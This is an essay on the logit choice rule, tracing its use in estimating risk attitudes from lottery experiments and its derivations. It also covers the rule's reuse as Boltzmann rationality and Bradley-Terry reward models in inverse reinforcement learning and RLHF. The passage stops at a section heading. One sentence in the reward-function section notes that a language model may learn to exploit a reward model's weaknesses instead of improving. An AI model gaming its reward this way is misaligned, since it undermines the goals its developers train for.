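# Logit choice noise in the economics of risk and Boltzmann-rational models in reward learning

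## Noisy choices and the need for a model of the noise

The logit rule gives the probability that a person picks one option over another, given the value the person attaches to each. The probability rises with an option's value, and a single number, the precision of choice, determines how steeply. Economists use the rule, which some call the Luce model, to estimate attitudes to risk from the gambles people accept and refuse. AI researchers use the same rule to infer from human behaviour what people want an AI system to do. They call it Boltzmann rationality or, where people compare two things at a time, the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers in both fields try to recover the values behind people's choices, and those choices are noisy.

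### Lotteries and the utility of money

A lottery, in economics, is a list of possible sums of money with a probability for each. Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from a set of axioms in 1944, values a lottery by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here u(x) is the utility of receiving x, and a person who fits the theory prefers the lottery with the higher total. The historian of economics Moscati gives an example of how choices reveal utilities in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. The utility of $500 can be set at 0 and that of $1,000 at 1, because the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If someone is indifferent between $600 for certain and a lottery with a 40 percent chance of $500 and a 60 percent chance of $1,000,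 then the utility of $600 must be 0.6. The lottery pays $800 on average, so this person would give up an expected $200 to avoid the risk.

Measuring utility one sum at a time is laborious, and economists usually assume a family of curves instead. The commonest is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), with u(x) = ln x when ρ = 1

The single parameter ρ, relative risk aversion, sets how curved the utility of money is. Suppose a coin flip pays $100 or nothing. A person with ρ = 0 is risk-neutral and finds the flip as good as $50 for certain. The equivalent certain sum is about $37 at ρ = 0.3, $25 at ρ = 0.5, and only about $10 at ρ = 0.7. If the prize rises to $1,000, all of these sums rise tenfold, which is why the aversion is called constant and relative.

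### The same question asked twice

Blavatskyy (2007) points out in *Stochastic expected utility theory* that expected utility theory and nearly all its alternatives predict that a person will make the same choice every time they face the same pair of lotteries, unless they are exactly indifferent. Experiments have contradicted this prediction for more than seventy years.

In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee tried to measure the utility of money at Harvard. By Moscati's account, ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen played a version of poker dice with real coins. The experimenters showed a hand and named a prize. A participant could decline or roll five dice, winning the prize if the roll beat the hand and losing 5 cents if it didn't. Participants knew the odds and faced the same gambles repeatedly. *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional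 Menagerie* (Stott, 2006) reproduces the record of one participant, B-I, for a gamble with a one-in-three chance of winning, which breaks even at a prize of about 10 cents. B-I always declined when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. In between, the share of acceptances rose smoothly with the prize. Mosteller and Nogee had expected this kind of variation. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had shown in the 1920s that people who compare the same two lights more than once do not always pick the same one as brighter, and he had used the frequencies to rank the lights. Mosteller and Nogee similarly used the frequency of acceptance to find the prize at which a participant was indifferent between accepting and declining.

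Later experimenters measured how often people reversed their choices. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) asked 80 people to choose between the lotteries in 100 pairs on two occasions, seven to ten days apart. They shuffled the questions and swapped left and right the second time, and paid each participant by playing out one of the chosen lotteries. About a quarter of the answers changed, though some participants changed none and others as many as half. In *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity* (Ballinger and Wilcox, 1997), 120 participants reversed 21 percent of their choices over 25 repeated questions, with rates from 11 to 30 percent depending on the question. Across the eight experiments Stott tabulated, the average rate ranges from 12 to 33 percent. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would reverse half the time,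 so a rate of 25 percent is midway between perfect consistency and chance.

Changes in people's circumstances over a week may explain some of these reversals, but not all of them. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, notes that substantial switching also occurs between trials a few minutes apart, with no change in wealth or anything else of obvious relevance. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested whether the order of the questions matters by giving each participant the same pairs four times, sometimes in the same order and sometimes in a different one. In their first experiment, participants made the same choice in 80.7 percent of comparisons between repetitions, and matching the order made no difference. Indifference is not a general explanation either, since Orme and Hey let participants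 declare themselves indifferent and still found a quarter of the answers inconsistent.

A rival explanation to error is that people randomise on purpose, because they like to spread their bets. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments designed to separate the two. Some participants did let a coin decide when offered the option. But the mixtures people chose openly did not match the proportions in their own repeated choices, and when the coin flip cost money, 165 of 221 participants never took it. People reversed their choices most often when their estimated utilities for the two lotteries were nearly equal. So some people do mix deliberately, but this does not account for most of the inconsistency, which has a pattern that a formula might capture.

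### Why one contrary choice defeats a deterministic theory

Suppose a person takes $20 for certain instead of the coin flip for $100, and a little later takes the coin flip instead of $30 for certain. Under CRRA utility, the first choice requires ρ of at least 0.57 and the second requires ρ of at most 0.42, so no value satisfies both. A different utility curve would not help, because anyone who prefers $20 to the flip, and $30 to $20, should prefer $30 to the flip.

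The standard way to estimate a parameter such as ρ is maximum likelihood. For each trial value of ρ, the analyst calculates the probability of each choice the person made and multiplies these probabilities together, assuming the choices are independent. The product is the likelihood of that value, and the estimate is the value with the highest likelihood. A deterministic theory gives the preferred option probability one and the other option probability zero, so a single contrary choice reduces the likelihood to zero, however well the trial value fits the other ninety-nine choices. Here every value of ρ conflicts with at least one choice, so every value has likelihood zero and the analyst cannot use the data to rank them.

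To estimate risk preferences, the analyst has to add an error specification, which is an assumption about where noise enters a choice, how it is distributed and what its size depends on. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) note in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making Under Risk* that the field's theories are deterministic, yet no one can estimate risk preferences without some assumption about noise.

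### The logit rule for two options

The logit rule is one such assumption. For options A and B with values V(A) and V(B), it gives

P(A) = exp(βV(A)) / [exp(βV(A)) + exp(βV(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

One way to derive the rule is to add random noise with a particular bell-shaped distribution to the difference in value. The choice probability depends only on that difference and on β, the precision. If A is worth 1 more than B, a person with β = 1 chooses A with probability 0.73, and a person with β = 3 chooses it with probability 0.95. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss whatever the values are, and as β grows without limit the rule approaches the deterministic theory. If β times the difference in value is 2, the formula implies that the person picks the better option 88 percent of the time and reverses 21 percent of repeated choices, which is the average reversal rate that Ballinger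 and Wilcox observed.

The simplest alternative is a tremble, a fixed chance that the person picks at random regardless of the options' values. With two options, this makes a mistake equally likely on easy and hard questions. The table applies both assumptions to the two choices above ($20 over the flip, then the flip over $30), with money in dollars.

| Trial value of ρ | Sure sum as good as the flip | Mistakes implied | Likelihood, tremble with a 10 percent chance of a mistake | Likelihood, logit rule with β = 1 |
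|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $37 | one large | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | $25 | two small | 0.01 | 0.072 |
| 0.7 | $10 | one large | 0.09 | 0.056 |

Under the tremble, only the number of mistakes counts, so ρ = 0.5 is the worst of the three values. Under the logit rule, a large mistake is much less likely than a small one, and ρ = 0.5 is the best. The choices and the utility function are the same in both columns, so the ranking reverses only because the assumption about noise changes.

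Real data sets are larger, but the dependence remains. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, show that with a constant chance of a mistake, maximum likelihood picks the parameters that give the fewest wrong predictions. They wanted to know whether that assumption describes people better than additive noise does. Because nobody observes a person's true preferences, they had to fit preferences and noise together. They combined nine theories of preference with each kind of noise and fitted every combination separately to each of Orme and Hey's 80 participants. The constant chance of a mistake fitted better for many participants and additive noise for many others, and Carbone and Hey concluded that searching for one best error model for everybody would be seriously misleading. Stott compared 256 models and found a similar dependence. The best model used the logit rule, but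 which formula did best for one part of a model depended on the formulas in the other parts.

Estimates can be poor even when the noise model is right. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox simulated people whose preferences and noise he knew exactly, estimated each person's parameters from 100 choices, and used the estimates to predict 50 new ones. The true probabilities would have explained perhaps 60 or 70 percent of the variation between people, but the estimated ones explained barely 10 percent. More choices per person would shrink this shortfall, which comes from small samples, but would not correct a wrong assumption about the noise.

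### Reward functions

AI developers face the same estimation problem with different kinds of choices. A reward function is a numerical score of outcomes or behaviour that developers train an AI system to maximise. It is easy to write down for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for a helpful answer or considerate driving, so researchers try to learn it from people. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they infer the reward function from observed behaviour. For example, a program can use the routes a driver takes to estimate how the driver weighs time against tolls. Such behaviour is a sequence of actions, so modelling it requires an extension of the two-option rule.

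The other main source of evidence is direct comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, people judge pairs of answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from a public data set. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human judge preferred the second answer. From many such judgements developers train a reward model, typically a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the estimated reward. The probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is, by assumption,

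P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(1) − r(2)]))

where r is the reward. This is the logit rule again, with β set to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the likelihood of the recorded judgements, just as an economist would adjust ρ, although the reward model has vastly more parameters. And because only differences in reward enter the formula, adding the same amount to every answer's reward changes nothing, so the comparisons can never reveal an absolute level.

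The two fields use their estimates differently. An economist who has estimated ρ may use it to describe people or to predict their choices. A developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly on the learned reward, so an error in the inferred values changes what the language model pursues. Liu and colleagues warn that the language model may come to exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

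Economists long treated the noise as a technical afterthought to the theory of preference. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five noise models and concluded that, for prediction, which one an analyst uses may matter far more than whether the analyst uses expected utility or a leading rival. In both economics and AI, an analyst who adopts the logit rule is also deciding how much a surprising choice should count against a proposed set of values. What does the analyst infer about those values when the assumed noise is wrong?

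## Four derivations of the logit rule and what each says the noise is

Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have derived the logit rule from at least four starting points: a regularity in choice frequencies, hidden influences on value, an observer's ignorance, and the effort of studying the options. All four lead to the same formula, so how well it fits a set of choices cannot show which derivation is right. The derivations differ on what the noise is, and therefore on whether choosing the lower-valued option is a mistake.

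### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published an axiom about choice frequencies in 1959. Suppose a café sells coffee, tea and milk, and a customer orders coffee 50 percent of the time, tea 30 percent and milk 20 percent. If the café runs out of milk, the axiom requires the odds of coffee against tea to stay at 5 to 3, so the customer now orders coffee with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5 percent. For any set of options S within a larger set C,

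P(i from S) = P(i from C) / [sum of P(j from C) over every j in S]

Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It tends to fail when some of the options closely resemble each other.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, sets out how the axiom leads to a formula. Assume that no probability is exactly zero or one, and give each option a strength v(i) equal to its probability in the full set. The axiom then becomes

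P(i from S) = v(i) / [sum of v(j) over every j in S]

Multiplying every strength by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios of strengths have meaning. Because the strengths are positive, an analyst can write each one as v(i) = exp(βV(i)). Substituting this into the formula gives the logit rule.

The last step is only a change of notation. If choice frequencies satisfy the axiom, some set of numbers V reproduces them, whatever the person is trying to do. The analyst makes a substantive claim only when they identify V with something else, such as the expected utility of a lottery or the reward an AI system should pursue.

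The axiom is testable. If a customer picks coffee over tea with odds of 2 to 1, and tea over milk with odds of 3 to 1, then the customer must pick coffee over milk with odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time. In terms of V, the difference between coffee and milk is the sum of the other two differences. But the axiom doesn't explain why the customer sometimes orders tea instead of coffee. In Luce's derivation, the noise is a regularity of behaviour, which leaves open whether the less frequent orders are errors.

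### Differences and ratios of value

The identification of V matters because economists have made it in more than one way. If V is the expected utility of a lottery and v = exp(βV), the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference V(A) − V(B). Any model in which the probability is an increasing function of that difference alone is a strong utility model, and its noise is often called Fechner error, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner. A strict utility model is one in which the probability is v(A) / [v(A) + v(B)] for some positive measure v. The logit rule belongs to both families, but as Wilcox explains, other choices of v are possible. Charles Holt and Susan Laury used one in 2002, in their work on risk aversion. They took v = V^β, which gives

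P(A) = V(A)^β / [V(A)^β + V(B)^β] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[ln V(A) − ln V(B)]))

This is a logit rule in the logarithm of value, so the ratio of the two values determines the probability. Suppose a risk-neutral person, who values each lottery at its average payout, chooses first between lotteries worth $50 and $40, then between lotteries worth $5 and $4. Under the difference form with β = 0.1, the person picks the better lottery 73 percent of the time in the first choice and 52 percent in the second. Under the log form with β = 4.5, the person picks it 73 percent of the time in both, because the better lottery is worth 1.25 times as much each time.

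The log form works only if every value is positive, but the CRRA formula gives negative utilities when ρ is above 1. The log form's predictions also change if the analyst adds a constant to every utility. Expected utility theory treats the zero of the scale as arbitrary, so an analyst who uses the log form has to justify a particular zero. The difference form doesn't depend on the zero, but it does depend on the unit of the scale, since doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β.

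### Shocks to value

Thurstone had described a process that could generate choice frequencies as early as 1927. Each time a person looks at a light, in this account, it produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next. The impression of option i is V(i) + X(i), a fixed value plus a random shock, and the person picks the option with the highest total. This is a random utility model. In the case closest to Luce's axiom, the shocks are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between two such shocks is also normal, so

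P(A) = Φ([V(A) − V(B)] / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Econometricians call this the probit model. For pairs of options it is hard to distinguish from the logit rule. With coffee at 2 to 1 over tea and tea at 3 to 1 over milk, Thurstone's model predicts that the customer picks coffee over milk 86.5 percent of the time, against 85.7 percent under Luce's axiom. Luce printed a table of such near-coincidences in 1959.

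Thurstone regarded the normal distribution as provisional and suggested that others might fit better. The one that reproduces Luce's axiom exactly is the Gumbel distribution, which older papers call the double exponential or the Weibull. For a standard Gumbel shock,

P(X < x) = exp(−e^(−x))

It peaks at zero and has a longer tail on the right than on the left. Yellott gives a short proof, which he credits to the psychologists Eric Holman and Anthony Marley. The version below includes the precision.

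1. The person picks the option with the highest V(i) + X(i)/β, which is also the option with the highest βV(i) + X(i). A larger β means smaller shocks.
2. Write X(i) as −ln Y(i). If X(i) is a standard Gumbel variable, then Y(i) has the distribution of the waiting time for an event that occurs at random, once per minute on average.
3. The total βV(i) − ln Y(i) is highest for the option with the smallest Y(i) / exp(βV(i)). That ratio is also a waiting time, for an event that occurs exp(βV(i)) times per minute on average.
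4. The choice is therefore a race between alarm clocks that ring at random. The chance that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, or exp(βV(i)) / [sum of exp(βV(j))], and this is the logit rule.

For pairs of options, other distributions of the shocks lead to the same rule, because only the difference between two shocks matters. Yellott proved that if the rule must also hold for sets of three, and the shocks are independent with a common distribution, only the Gumbel works. He also found a weaker premise that singles out the Gumbel. Suppose a person chooses among k identical cups of coffee, k cups of tea and k glasses of milk. The premise is that the chance of getting coffee does not depend on k, which seems reasonable. In a random utility model each cup or glass has its own shock, so the choice depends on the highest of the k shocks for each kind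 of drink. The highest of k Gumbel shocks is distributed like a single Gumbel shock plus ln k, so all three kinds gain the same amount and the probabilities don't change.

Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block brought Luce's and Thurstone's results into economics in 1960 (McFadden 1976, *Quantal Choice Analysis*). McFadden, who had given his own proof about the Gumbel distribution in 1973, saw that economists could interpret the shocks in a new way, as fixed differences between people. A population whose members have different but unchanging utilities produces the same choice frequencies as one person who draws new utilities before each choice, if the experimenter samples people at random and gives each a single choice. Everyone in such a population can be perfectly rational. If 73 percent choose A, the other 27 percent simply prefer B. Looking back in ACCESS Magazine, McFadden described a distribution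 of tastes with a tipping point at which people switch from one option to another, and which moves as costs change.

The same reading can apply to a single person. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how the two fields infer preferences from behaviour, treats the economists' shocks as parts of the reward that the person observes and the analyst does not. For example, a driver may take the slower road because they need to stop at a pharmacy. The choice looks random to someone who has only the map, but it is the best route given everything the driver knows.

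The same mathematics also allows the shock to be an error. Thurstone's shocks were fluctuations in perception, so a light could look brighter on one occasion without being brighter. Wilcox notes that an analyst can treat the noise in choices between lotteries as error in how the person computes or perceives the difference in value, whereas economists usually treat it as something the person sees and the analyst doesn't. In both cases the person maximises V plus a shock, and the analyst has to decide whether the shock is part of the option's value or an error in judging it.

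The same ambiguity arises in reward models for language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model by adding independent Gumbel shocks to the rewards of two answers. In Luce's terms, reward is the logarithm of strength. But developers usually pool judgements from many people. When 27 percent of those judgements favour the answer with the lower estimated reward, the cause may be carelessness, disagreement between judges, or prompt-related reasons that the reward model has missed, and the derivation works equally well for all three.

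### Maximum entropy

A third derivation starts from what an observer knows about the person's choices. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1957 that someone who has to assign probabilities from limited information should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the information. The entropy of a choice is

H = −[P(1) ln P(1) + P(2) ln P(2) + … + P(n) ln P(n)]

It is zero when the choice is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n options are equally likely. Suppose the observer knows the value of every option and the average value m that the person obtains, but nothing else about how the person chooses. To find the highest entropy subject to that average, and to the condition that the probabilities add up to one, the observer can use Lagrange multipliers. With β as the multiplier on the average value and μ as the multiplier on the sum of the probabilities,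 the condition for a maximum is

−ln P(i) − 1 + βV(i) + μ = 0

Every P(i) is therefore proportional to exp(βV(i)), and dividing by the sum gives the logit rule. The precision β is whatever value makes the average equal m.

When there are only two options and their values differ, the average value a person obtains is enough to fix the choice probabilities. With three options, different sets of probabilities can give the same average, and the maximum entropy rule picks out one of them. Suppose the options are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the person obtains 0.73 on average. They might choose the best option 73 percent of the time and the worst 27 percent, or the best 46 percent and the middle one 54 percent. Maximum entropy gives probabilities of 59, 28 and 13 percent, with β about 1.5.

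Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this argument to justify Boltzmann rationality as a model of people who teach robots. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, accepting an option that is good enough without looking for the best. They assume such a person's average reward falls short of the best available by ε, and derive the logit rule from that one constraint. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β for a given set of options. With two options worth 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.01 gives β = 4.6, a shortfall of 0.1 gives 2.2, and a shortfall of 0.5 gives zero, which is random choice. Larger shortfalls give a negative β, meaning the person picks the worse option more than half the time.

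Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, and that the derivation adds no other assumptions about how people choose. That is too strong if satisficing has Simon's meaning. A person who takes the first option they notice that is worth at least 0.4 might choose equally often between options worth 1 and 0.5, and never choose one worth 0. Their average reward would be 0.75. The logit rule with the same average would give the worst option a probability of about 12 percent. Maximum entropy is a reasonable way to assign probabilities when an observer knows only the average reward, but an observer who has watched this person for a while knows more and should use a different distribution.

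In this derivation, the noise is the observer's ignorance. The chooser may be making mistakes, acting on hidden reasons or following a fixed rule that the observer has not worked out, and the argument for the logit rule is the same in each case.

### Costly attention

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2011), the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derive the logit rule from the behaviour of someone who does not know what the options are worth and finds it costly to learn. They use the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced to economics. The person chooses how to learn so as to maximise the expected value of the option they pick, minus the cost of the information. In the paper's example, an employer can interview candidates before hiring one, and must decide what to ask and how much to ask.

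The cost depends on how closely the person's choices track the true values. Let P₀(i) be how often the person would pick option i on average over all the situations they might face, and P(i) how often they pick it in the situation they are actually in. If the person learns nothing, the two are equal and attention costs nothing. Otherwise the cost is a price κ times the expected value of

P(1) ln[P(1)/P₀(1)] + … + P(n) ln[P(n)/P₀(n)]

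For given averages P₀, the person maximises the expected value of the choice minus this cost. The condition for a maximum has almost the same form as before, and the solution is

P(i) = P₀(i) exp(V(i)/κ) / [sum of P₀(j) exp(V(j)/κ)]

If the options look alike before the person studies them, every P₀ is the same and cancels out. This leaves the logit rule with β = 1/κ, so choices are more precise when information is easier to acquire. Zeng and colleagues obtain the same weighted formula for someone who is penalized for departing from a default way of choosing. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a related result by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun that the logit rule is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy to investigate them.

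Matějka and McKay emphasise that when the options look different beforehand, the choice depends on prior beliefs as well as true payoffs. Suppose an employer expects graduates of a certain university to be better and hires them over other candidates 80 percent of the time. Faced with one of these graduates and another candidate who are equally good, the employer still picks the graduate 80 percent of the time. An analyst who fits the ordinary logit rule with β = 1 would conclude that the employer values the graduate more by ln 4, or about 1.4 units. The employer's choices actually reflect an expectation that would change with better information, rather than a preference for the graduate.

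Here the noise is a mistake in the sense that someone who knew the values would choose differently. But making the mistake is not irrational, because avoiding it would have taken more effort than it was worth.

### What the noise is worth

These accounts differ on how well off people are when they choose for themselves. If a person with β = 1 chooses between option A, worth 1, and option B, worth 0, they pick A with probability 0.73. If the noise contributes no value, the average value of what they pick is therefore also 0.73.

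If the shocks are real benefits, the person gets V plus the shock. The alarm clocks provide a quick way to calculate the average. The first of several clocks to ring behaves like a single clock whose rate is the sum of all the rates. Translated back into values, this means that the best total on offer has the same distribution as a single option worth

(1/β) ln[exp(βV(1)) + … + exp(βV(n))]

plus one Gumbel shock. A standard Gumbel shock averages 0.577, so an economist normally shifts the shocks to average zero. The expression above, which Rawat and Rust call the log-sum, is then the expected value of having the choice. In the example it is ln(e + 1) = 1.31. That exceeds the value of A itself, because the person picks B only on the occasions when unseen circumstances make B better.

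The log-sum exceeds 0.73 by 0.58, which is exactly the entropy of the choice. To see why, take the logarithm of the logit rule:

ln P(i) = βV(i) − ln[exp(βV(1)) + … + exp(βV(n))]

Multiplying each side by P(i), summing over the options and rearranging shows that the log-sum equals the average value of the chosen option plus H/β, so the entropy term is the average contribution of the shocks. The shock to the chosen option averages 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B, because B is worth 1 less than A and is chosen only when its shock exceeds A's by more than 1.

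Some work in inverse reinforcement learning reaches 1.31 by assuming instead that the person values entropy in their own choices. Someone who maximises average value plus H/β also follows the logit rule, but because they like to randomise. Rawat and Rust draw this contrast between the two fields, mainly for sequences of decisions, and question whether people care about the entropy of their own choices at all.

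The figure is lower when attention is costly. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 0, the person initially thinks each is equally likely to be the better one, and information costs 1 per nat. The best policy picks the better option with probability 0.73. Subtracting the 0.11 that the attention costs leaves an expected payoff of 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Now suppose a helper knows V but not the shocks, and always supplies A.

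| What the noise is | Value when the person chooses | Value when the helper always supplies A | Effect of the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 0.73 | 1 | +0.27 |
| Limited attention | 0.62 | 1 | +0.38 |
| Benefits the observer cannot see | 1.31 | 1 | −0.31 |
| A taste for mixing | 1.31 | 1 | −0.31 |

The helper estimates V correctly in every row but still makes the person worse off in two. Adding an option can also help or hurt, depending on what the noise is. If someone adds a third option worth 0, the person picks A only 58 percent of the time. If the noise consists of mistakes, the average value falls from 0.73 to 0.58. If the shocks are real benefits, the log-sum rises from 1.31 to 1.55, because the extra option is occasionally the best one.

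A developer who fits a reward model and trains a language model to score as highly as possible on it is in the helper's position. Averaging out the judges' inconsistency as mistakes makes sense if the judges were tired or hurried. If they disagreed because they wanted different things from the answer, always producing the majority's favourite makes the minority worse off, and a system that first asked users what they needed would serve them better. In the example, such a system would learn the shocks before acting, so it could match but not exceed the 1.31 that people get by choosing for themselves.

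Choice frequencies alone cannot show which row applies, because the person picks A 73 percent of the time in all of them. If people become much more consistent when an experimenter tells them what the options are worth, limited attention was probably responsible. Noise from hidden benefits would remain, since the person already knew about them. Asking the same person again under the same conditions helps to separate wavering from stable disagreement between people. Earlier experimenters recorded reversals within minutes, which are hard to attribute to pharmacies and other changing circumstances, at least for lotteries that pay only money.

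### People who randomise on purpose

Experiments support a taste for mixing more than Rawat and Rust's doubt might suggest. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva gave people the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier experiments. Others came in a row, and the experimenters told participants in advance that the question would be repeated. A large majority gave inconsistent answers in both conditions. When the repetitions came in a row, participants had not forgotten their last answer and their circumstances had not changed, so the natural explanation is that many varied their answers deliberately.

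Expected utility theory cannot explain a strict preference for mixing. The expected utility of a coin flip between lotteries A and B is halfway between the utilities of A and B, so the flip can never be better than the preferred lottery. In 1985 the economist Mark Machina described a model with preferences that do allow strictly preferring to mix. Wilcox points out that in models of this kind, an analyst cannot assume that the lottery a person picks more often is the one they value more. Deliberate mixing would therefore affect the inferred ranking as well as the amount of noise. Wilcox judged the evidence for these models scant and unpromising in 2008, but that was before Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment.

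The experiments by Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues are evidence against deliberate mixing as the main source of inconsistency. The stronger evidence is that the mixtures participants chose explicitly didn't match the proportions in their repeated choices, as they should have if a single taste for variety produced both. Participants were also reluctant to pay for a coin flip, but this is weak evidence on its own because anyone who wants to mix can vary their answers for free.

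Evidence that people mix deliberately does not show that they have the particular taste the logit rule requires. A person who values entropy at H/β would gain ln 2, or 0.69, from a coin flip between two equally good options at β = 1. That is more than two thirds of the difference between A and B in the example. Someone who flips a coin because they cannot decide, or because they want to avoid regret, may randomise willingly but gain far less. To count the entropy term as part of a person's welfare, an analyst would need evidence of how much that person values mixing, and choice frequencies do not provide it.

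### Whether there is a true preference behind the noise

AI researchers usually treat the noise as error. Cundy and Filan write that people make choices they admit are suboptimal, because of weak willpower, inconsistent attitudes to time or a lack of foresight. Inferring people's "true" preferences, they write, means accounting for this irrationality. In their example, someone who has to cross a city chooses between walking and a taxi out of habit, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. A program that assumed perfect choice could conclude that the person enjoys sitting in taxis.

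The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to this way of thinking in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticise behavioural welfare economics, which tries to recover people's preferences by removing the effects of error from their choices. They argue that this method treats a person as a rational agent with coherent preferences, enclosed in a psychological shell that interferes with its decisions. Psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists. People's choices result from ordinary mental processes that depend on context, so removing lapses in attention or reasoning need not leave a consistent ranking.

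The objection applies to the logit rule, with V as the inner agent and the shocks as the shell. If a person forms a view of two lotteries only when asked, the rule will still fit their answers and produce an estimate of V. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the estimate describes a view the person held before being asked.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that analysts can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. The taxi example supports this reply. We can call the habit a mistake if the person would have borrowed the bicycle had someone mentioned it, and would have been glad of the suggestion. Judging this one error requires much less than a complete and consistent ranking of every way to cross the city.

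Hausman's defence works best where people would recognise their own errors. A participant who misreads a probability and regrets the answer has clearly made one. It is much less clear what would count as an error for someone who wavers between two lotteries of nearly equal value, understands both and is content with either. People reverse themselves most often in such close comparisons. Mosteller and Nogee's participant B-I, who always refused a prize of 7 cents and always accepted one of 16, had a definite attitude to both gambles. For the prizes in between, the estimated utilities may only reflect how often B-I happened to say yes.

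## From single choices to sequences of actions and human comparisons

A choice between two lotteries is a single decision. A driver who turns left at a junction will face more junctions, so the value of the turn depends on what the driver does later. To apply the logit rule to such sequences, an analyst has to assume something about what people expect of their own future choices, including the noise in them. Economists worked out one answer in the 1980s, and AI researchers later reached the same equations from a different starting point.

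### Rust's bus engines

In 1987 the economist John Rust published a study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the old engine and risked a breakdown or paid to replace it. Rust knew every engine's mileage, but Zurcher did not always treat engines with the same mileage alike. A deterministic model based on mileage alone cannot explain this. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also had information missing from the records, such as a mechanic's report, and represented it as Gumbel shocks to the reward of each action.

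The immediate reward for taking action a in state s is r(s,a), where s is the state that the analyst observes (here, the mileage). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on next month's rewards relative to this month's. Rawat and Rust set out the derivation, which has four steps.

1. Let V(s) be the value of arriving in state s, averaged over the shocks that the person has yet to see. The action value of a is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × [average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′].
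2. The person sees this month's shocks and picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + X(a)/β, where X(a) is a Gumbel shock shifted to average zero.
3. The best of several options with Gumbel shocks is worth the log-sum on average, so V(s) = (1/β) ln[sum of exp(βQ(s,a)) over every action a].
4. The choice in step 2 has the same form as a single choice, so P(a in s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / [sum of exp(βQ(s,a′)) over every action a′].

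Steps 1 and 3 together make up the smoothed Bellman equation. It uses the log-sum in place of the highest action value in the ordinary Bellman equation, which describes a perfect planner. An analyst can solve it by starting from any guess at the action values and substituting repeatedly, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. To estimate Zurcher's costs, Rust solved the equation for many trial costs and kept the ones that made the recorded decisions most likely.

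Suppose the superintendent plans for only two months, and β and γ are both 1. Replacing an engine costs 3 in either month, and a new engine costs nothing further. Keeping the old one costs 1 in the first month and 2 in the second. A superintendent who keeps the engine now will choose between costs of 2 and 3 next month, a choice worth ln(e⁻² + e⁻³) = −1.69. The action value of keeping is therefore −2.69, against −3 for replacing, so the superintendent keeps the engine 58 percent of the time. An analyst who applied the logit rule to the first month's costs alone would expect 88 percent. After observing 58 percent, the analyst would conclude that keeping the engine saves only 0.31 this month, when it saves 2.

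The derivation assumes that the shocks are drawn anew each month. A permanently faulty gearbox that Zurcher knew about would violate this assumption, since it would affect every later decision. Rawat and Rust call this assumption and the Gumbel distribution restrictive, and explain that economists adopted them largely to keep the computation manageable.

### An agent rewarded for mixing

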